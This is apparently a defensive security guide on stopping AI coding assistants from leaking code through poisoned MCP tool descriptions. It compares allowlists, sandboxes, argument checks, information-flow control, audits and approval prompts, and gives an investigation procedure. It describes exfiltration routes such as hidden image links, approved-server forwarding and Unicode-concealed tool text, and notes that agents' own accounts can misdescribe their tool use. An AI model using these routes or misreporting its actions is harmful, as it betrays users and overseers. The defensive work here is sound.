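The routes that the allowlist covers depend on where it runs. A list in the client can block images and link previews from unknown domains, but not connections made by a local MCP server or a program that the model wrote. Blocking those requires a firewall or a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a process can use. A sandbox around the assistant's commands would block a network request hidden in the new unit tests if the assistant ran them there, but not if a build server ran them later.

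A sandbox that confines only shell commands may also leave the most direct route open, because it doesn't cover calls that the client itself sends to remote MCP servers. A company therefore needs to check which processes the sandbox covers and which destinations it allows in each version of Claude Code, Codex or Copilot it uses. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) makes the related point that skipping approval for actions inside a sandbox is safe only if somebody has configured the sandbox correctly.

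In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) generated 91 variants of malicious tools and tested them against an allowlist of destinations. The allowlist stopped all 71 variants that sent data to the attacker's own server, but none of the 20 that sent it to an approved server. The tool's own code stole the data in these tests, but an allowlist would also fail to stop theft through a poisoned description if the attacker's server were approved. A developer who approves the documentation tool adds that server to the list. Attackers who know about a list can also look for a permitted service that will forward data to them.

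### Looking for the user's code in arguments

For approved destinations, the client has to examine what it is about to send. Suppose it lists all 193 runs of eight consecutive tokens in the 200-token discount function. Before each call to an outside server, it counts how many of these runs appear in the arguments. A two-word documentation query contains none, while a full copy of the function contains all 193. The forgotten password is only five tokens long, so the client needs a separate rule that searches for that exact string.

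This check covers hidden calls and calls that the developer wanted. The client could also apply it to image and link addresses. It cannot detect a local program opening the file, and it is useful only for data sent to outsiders, because the assistant's own editing tools routinely receive code.

PACE keeps a register of protected values, such as credentials and source code, and searches each proposed tool call for them, including in some standard re-encodings. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this search misses content the model has reworded or broken up. The model can reword content even when the attacker didn't plan it. In the ToolLeak experiments, the malicious tool often received the substance of a system prompt in different words.

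On eight benchmarks with three families of models, PACE as a whole had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. It reduced agents' task completion rate by at most three percentage points. Most of the gain came from another of its checks, which tests whether the user's request authorises what the call would do, so these results do not show how well the text comparison works alone. Li and colleagues searched for attacks adapted to PACE and had no success in 30 attempts, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%.

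A separate language model can compare outgoing text with a user's protected records when the wording has changed. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) built FlowSeal, a program that intercepts every call that writes or shares data. When necessary, it asks a model that has not seen the conversation to make this comparison. Across their tests, 0% to 3.3% of protected items leaked. Agents completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks with FlowSeal, compared with 75.9% under the best competing defence.

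In those tests, people tried to get somebody's personal information from an agent. Shim and colleagues assumed that the tools were honest and excluded poisoned tool descriptions. The comparison should still work when a description has caused the leak, because it does not depend on why the model wrote the text. But the system would have to treat a documentation search as sharing data, even though a search looks like reading it.

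### Marker strings

A marker string is a unique, harmless piece of text that a company plants in its code so it can search for copies elsewhere. The company might put a different marker in each project and look for them in tool arguments, raw answers and decrypted web traffic. Ordinary text will almost never contain a marker by chance, so a match is strong evidence that the text includes code from that project. A match does not prove theft, because an approved code formatter would also receive the marker.

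Finding no planted marker is much weaker evidence than finding one, because the marker may stay behind if the model sends only the line with the password or rewrites the function. Aun and colleagues used planted markers to detect leaks in their experiments, so their counts could miss data that left in another form.

A fake password placed in the code can reveal a theft without relying on the company's logs or any record on the developer's machine. The system raises an alarm only when somebody tries to log in with the password. The alarm identifies the project but not how the code was taken, unless each copy of the code has a different fake password.

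### Reviewing the trace

A reviewer can also look for calls that the task did not need, such as the extra logging call in the Log-To-Leak attack. This check misses code placed in a query the developer did want, unless the reviewer reads the call's arguments. It also misses images that the client loads and files that a local program opens.

Hao and Tan judged attacks from traces rather than from the agent's own account, because that account can omit, rename or misdescribe the tools it used. They also found that a list of a server's abilities can show whether data could move from one tool to another, but a trace is needed to confirm that it moved.

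*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this work with NeuroTaint, a system that audits the full log after a session. It checks later tool calls for content from an untrusted source, comparing meaning as well as wording. If it finds none, it removes or changes the source and tests whether the agent would still have made the call. It also tracks data that an agent saves in memory and uses in a later session.

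NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the data flows it should have in 400 scenarios that the researchers built themselves, and 92.1% of its reports were correct. The sources were web pages, emails and similar material, so a company worried about tool descriptions would have to add them as a source and test again. The audit runs afterwards, so it can reveal a theft but not prevent it.

### Tracking data by origin

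Information-flow control labels data when it enters the system and checks the labels at each tool call. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe two kinds of label. An integrity label records whether the data came from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. If the model writes *z* after reading *x* and *y*, only people who may read both *x* and *y* may read *z*:

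readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Suppose that only the developer and their employer may read the discount function, while anyone may read the name of the testing library. After the model has read both, everything it writes is labeled as readable only by the developer and employer. A rule that every recipient must be a permitted reader would block a query containing the function. It would also block the harmless two-word query, because the label depends on what the model has read, whether or not the model copied any of it.

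CaMeL and a similar system, FIDES, reduce this problem by storing untrusted data in named variables. The model that plans the work can pass a variable to a tool without reading its contents, and a second model, which has no access to tools, processes the contents when necessary. This suits tasks such as forwarding an email, but it helps less when the developer has pasted the function into the request, because the planning model reads the request.

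*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports the tests of FIDES, and Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, give the figures for CaMeL. Prudentia is a version of FIDES in which Kolluri and colleagues made the planning model aware of the security rules. The table also includes FlowSeal and PACE, which combine origin tracking with their other checks:

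| System | Attacks | Tasks completed | Tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | None succeeded within its threat model | 77%, against 84% undefended | Trusted |
| FIDES, with GPT-4o | None succeeded, against 152 undefended | 41–59% depending on the setting, against 70–99% undefended | Trusted |
| Prudentia, on browser tasks | None succeeded, against 15–61% undefended | 50–85%, against 25–73% undefended | Trusted |
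| FlowSeal | 0–3.3% of protected items leaked | 72.4%, against 75.9% for the best competing defence | Trusted |
| PACE | Lowest success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons | At most three points fewer than undefended | Untrusted |

How much these defenses reduce task completion depends heavily on the model. With FIDES, agents completed 41% of travel tasks using GPT-4o and 68% using o1, a stronger reasoning model. Both models are now old, so the reduction would probably be smaller with current ones. Agents protected by Prudentia completed at least as many browser tasks as unprotected agents, partly because planted instructions no longer distracted them.

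The last column matters more for the discount function. Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude tool poisoning and trust the tools, and they say FIDES and CaMeL make the same assumption. Their rule for a tool that sends data out allows the call if the decision came from a trusted context or if every recipient may read the data. Here the context contains the developer's request, the pasted function and the tool's description. The system trusts all three, so the call meets the first condition and the function goes out with the query.

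A company could label third-party descriptions as untrusted. The call would then have to meet the second condition, which it would fail because the tool's operator is not permitted to read the function. This would stop the theft, but it would also block every legitimate query in the same session unless a person approved it. Running documentation searches in a separate session that does not contain the function would avoid this conflict.

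These systems have also had little testing against attackers who adapt to them. Narisetty and colleagues point out that adaptive attacks broke most of twelve earlier defences more than 90% of the time, although many had near-perfect reported results on fixed tests. They then used a small open model to test Progent, which applies fixed rules to each tool call. Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The researchers call this one small data point and used only one template for the adapted attack.

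### When the tool needs the code

A remote formatter has to receive the function it formats, so its server is on the allowlist and the function is supposed to be in the arguments. A content check would find the code in every call. Information-flow control would have to list the operator as a permitted reader for the tool to work. None of these defences can detect that the operator has kept a copy, because the theft happens after a legitimate delivery.

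The company can still limit what such a tool receives. The client could replace the password with a placeholder before sending the function and refuse to send other files from the project. Running the formatter locally without network access is safer, because the tool could then store any data it receives but not send it to anyone.

Aun and colleagues studied a malicious tool that needed network access because it extracted text from documents by sending them to an approved outside service. The tool kept a confidential salary sheet from an earlier call and added it to a later request about an invoice. MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that restricts which files and network destinations a tool can access, blocked a direct transfer to an unknown server in all three trials, but missed the salary sheet in all three.

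The researchers ran each call in a disposable copy of the tool that had never held any user's data. Each copy received only the documents that its destination was allowed to receive, so a copy that handled the invoice had no access to the salary sheet. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, while the other defences they tried leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. Calls that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds.

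This works for tools that the company runs itself, but it cannot wipe the memory of a remote server run by someone else. The design also assumes that a call's ordinary arguments contain nothing secret and that confidential material is sent separately with a label. That assumption fails if a model copies the discount function into a search query.

### Human approval

Only a person can decide whether to trust a formatter's operator with the code, and a person could also stop a suspicious documentation query. But people often approve prompts without reading them. In a study of 16 AI agent users reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

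*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do; some reports fall into both groups. The user's approval was therefore missing or uninformed in many of the cases where it might have helped, but these counts do not measure the risk of automatic approval because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

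Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave their agents more autonomy more often approved actions without close review. They cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting is a reasonable way to supervise visible work, but it offers little protection against a function copied into a tool call's argument, because the developer sees nothing that would make them interrupt.

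Vendors have responded to the number of approval prompts by reducing them. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, Anthropic introduced Claude Code's Auto Mode partly to reduce approval fatigue, while Codex and Copilot's command-line tool let users approve an action once or for longer. Lasting approval of the documentation tool is risky because the developer may grant it after seeing a harmless two-word query, and it then covers a later query that contains the function. Kolluri and colleagues report that Copilot Chat in VS Code runs read-only tools without an approval prompt. A documentation search changes nothing, so it could count as read-only even if it sends code to a third party.

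The prompts that remain often omit important information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that most prompts in released products show a raw command on one line, one of the least informative designs.

Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, points out that when a user approves the tool itself, the protocol does not require the approval screen to match the text that the model receives. Rashidi sent eight kinds of malicious tool text through a test client. All eight reached the model, and one was invisible on a simulated approval screen. The protocol also did not require new consent when a server changed a description after the user had approved it. The results were the same with three server libraries, but the experiment did not test the screens of released products. A client can fix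 both problems by displaying exactly what the model will read, with a visible symbol for any character it cannot draw, and by asking for approval again whenever the text changes.

Users might pay more attention to fewer, better prompts. With the model o3-mini, Kolluri and colleagues counted an average of 48.2 approval requests across the benchmark tasks that an ordinary agent completed, and 18.8 with FIDES. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes prompts that tie the user's approval to one exact effect. Agents completed all 97 ordinary tasks in its test with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. Simulated users answered those prompts, so the test does not show whether real people would read them. The paper also reports that approval gave no protection when the policy allowed an action without requiring approval.

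For the discount function, the client could combine approval with the argument check. It would send ordinary documentation queries automatically and ask for approval only if a query contained part of the developer's code. The prompt could show that the query includes 190 tokens of their function and a password. A developer who sees such a prompt once a month is more likely to read it than one who approves dozens of routine calls a day.

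### Investigating the pasted function

If the developer learns a week later that other users suspect the documentation tool of stealing code, the first step is to replace the database password, since the investigation can't make the old one safe again. The investigator should then save the conversation, the trace, the client's settings and any stored tool descriptions before anyone updates or removes the tool.

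It makes sense to begin with the records that contain full text, and to use the indirect ones to fill in the gaps:

| Step | What to compare | What a positive result establishes | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The arguments in the trace with the function and the password | The client sent the code in that call | Reworded copies, and calls that the client did not record in full |
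| 2 | The raw answer and generated files with the request, looking for unexpected addresses or network requests | The code had another way out | Whether the code left in a tool call |
| 3 | File-access and process logs with what each local tool should do | A local program opened a file it did not need | Theft of code that was only in the chat |
| 4 | Network and name-lookup logs with the calls in the trace | Something made a connection that the trace does not explain | Theft inside an expected, encrypted request |
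| 5 | The tool description from that day with the approved and current versions | The operator changed what the model reads | A description that was malicious from the start |
| 6 | Repeated test runs with and without the description | The description makes the model copy code | An effect too rare to appear in the test |

Step 1 can show whether the code was sent out. If the trace shows a successful query to the remote documentation server that contains the function, the server's operator received the function. If the trace includes full arguments and they contain neither the function nor the password, the model did not copy either verbatim in any recorded call. A trace that lists only tool names cannot show whether the code was sent, but an unnecessary call is a good reason to look for other records of that call.

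A positive result in step 2 still needs confirmation. An image address that contains part of the function shows that the model prepared the data for sending, but the client may have blocked the image. The client's web requests or the company's proxy can show whether the image loaded. If the suspicious request is in the unit tests, the investigator has to find every machine that ran them.

In step 4, the size of a request can help even when the investigator cannot read it. The discount function would add about 600 bytes to a query that normally contains a few dozen. Every web request also carries headers, so its size is best compared with that of other queries to the same tool. A 12-character password would not change the size noticeably.

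The first four steps examine whether and how the code left. Steps 5 and 6 examine why, because a model might also put code into a query by mistake. To test this, the investigator can replace the tool with a stand-in that records its arguments and sends them nowhere, and add a fake function that contains a marker. The assistant performs the same task 20 times with the tool's original description and 20 times with a plain one. If the marker reaches the stand-in in six runs with the original description and none with the plain one, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

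Twenty runs without a leak would be weaker evidence in the tool's favour. If the description caused a leak in 22% of runs, as in the ContextLeak trial on Claude Code, the chance of seeing no leaks in 20 runs would be under 1%. If it caused a leak in 5% of runs, the chance would be 36%. The test also needs the same client and model versions as the original session, since either can change the result.

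The database's login records may show whether anyone logged in with the old password from an unfamiliar address. Such a login would mean that somebody had obtained the password, but not necessarily from the documentation tool. The colleague who typed it into the function may also have saved it elsewhere. If the first such login came before the developer pasted the function into the assistant, that intruder must have got the password another way.
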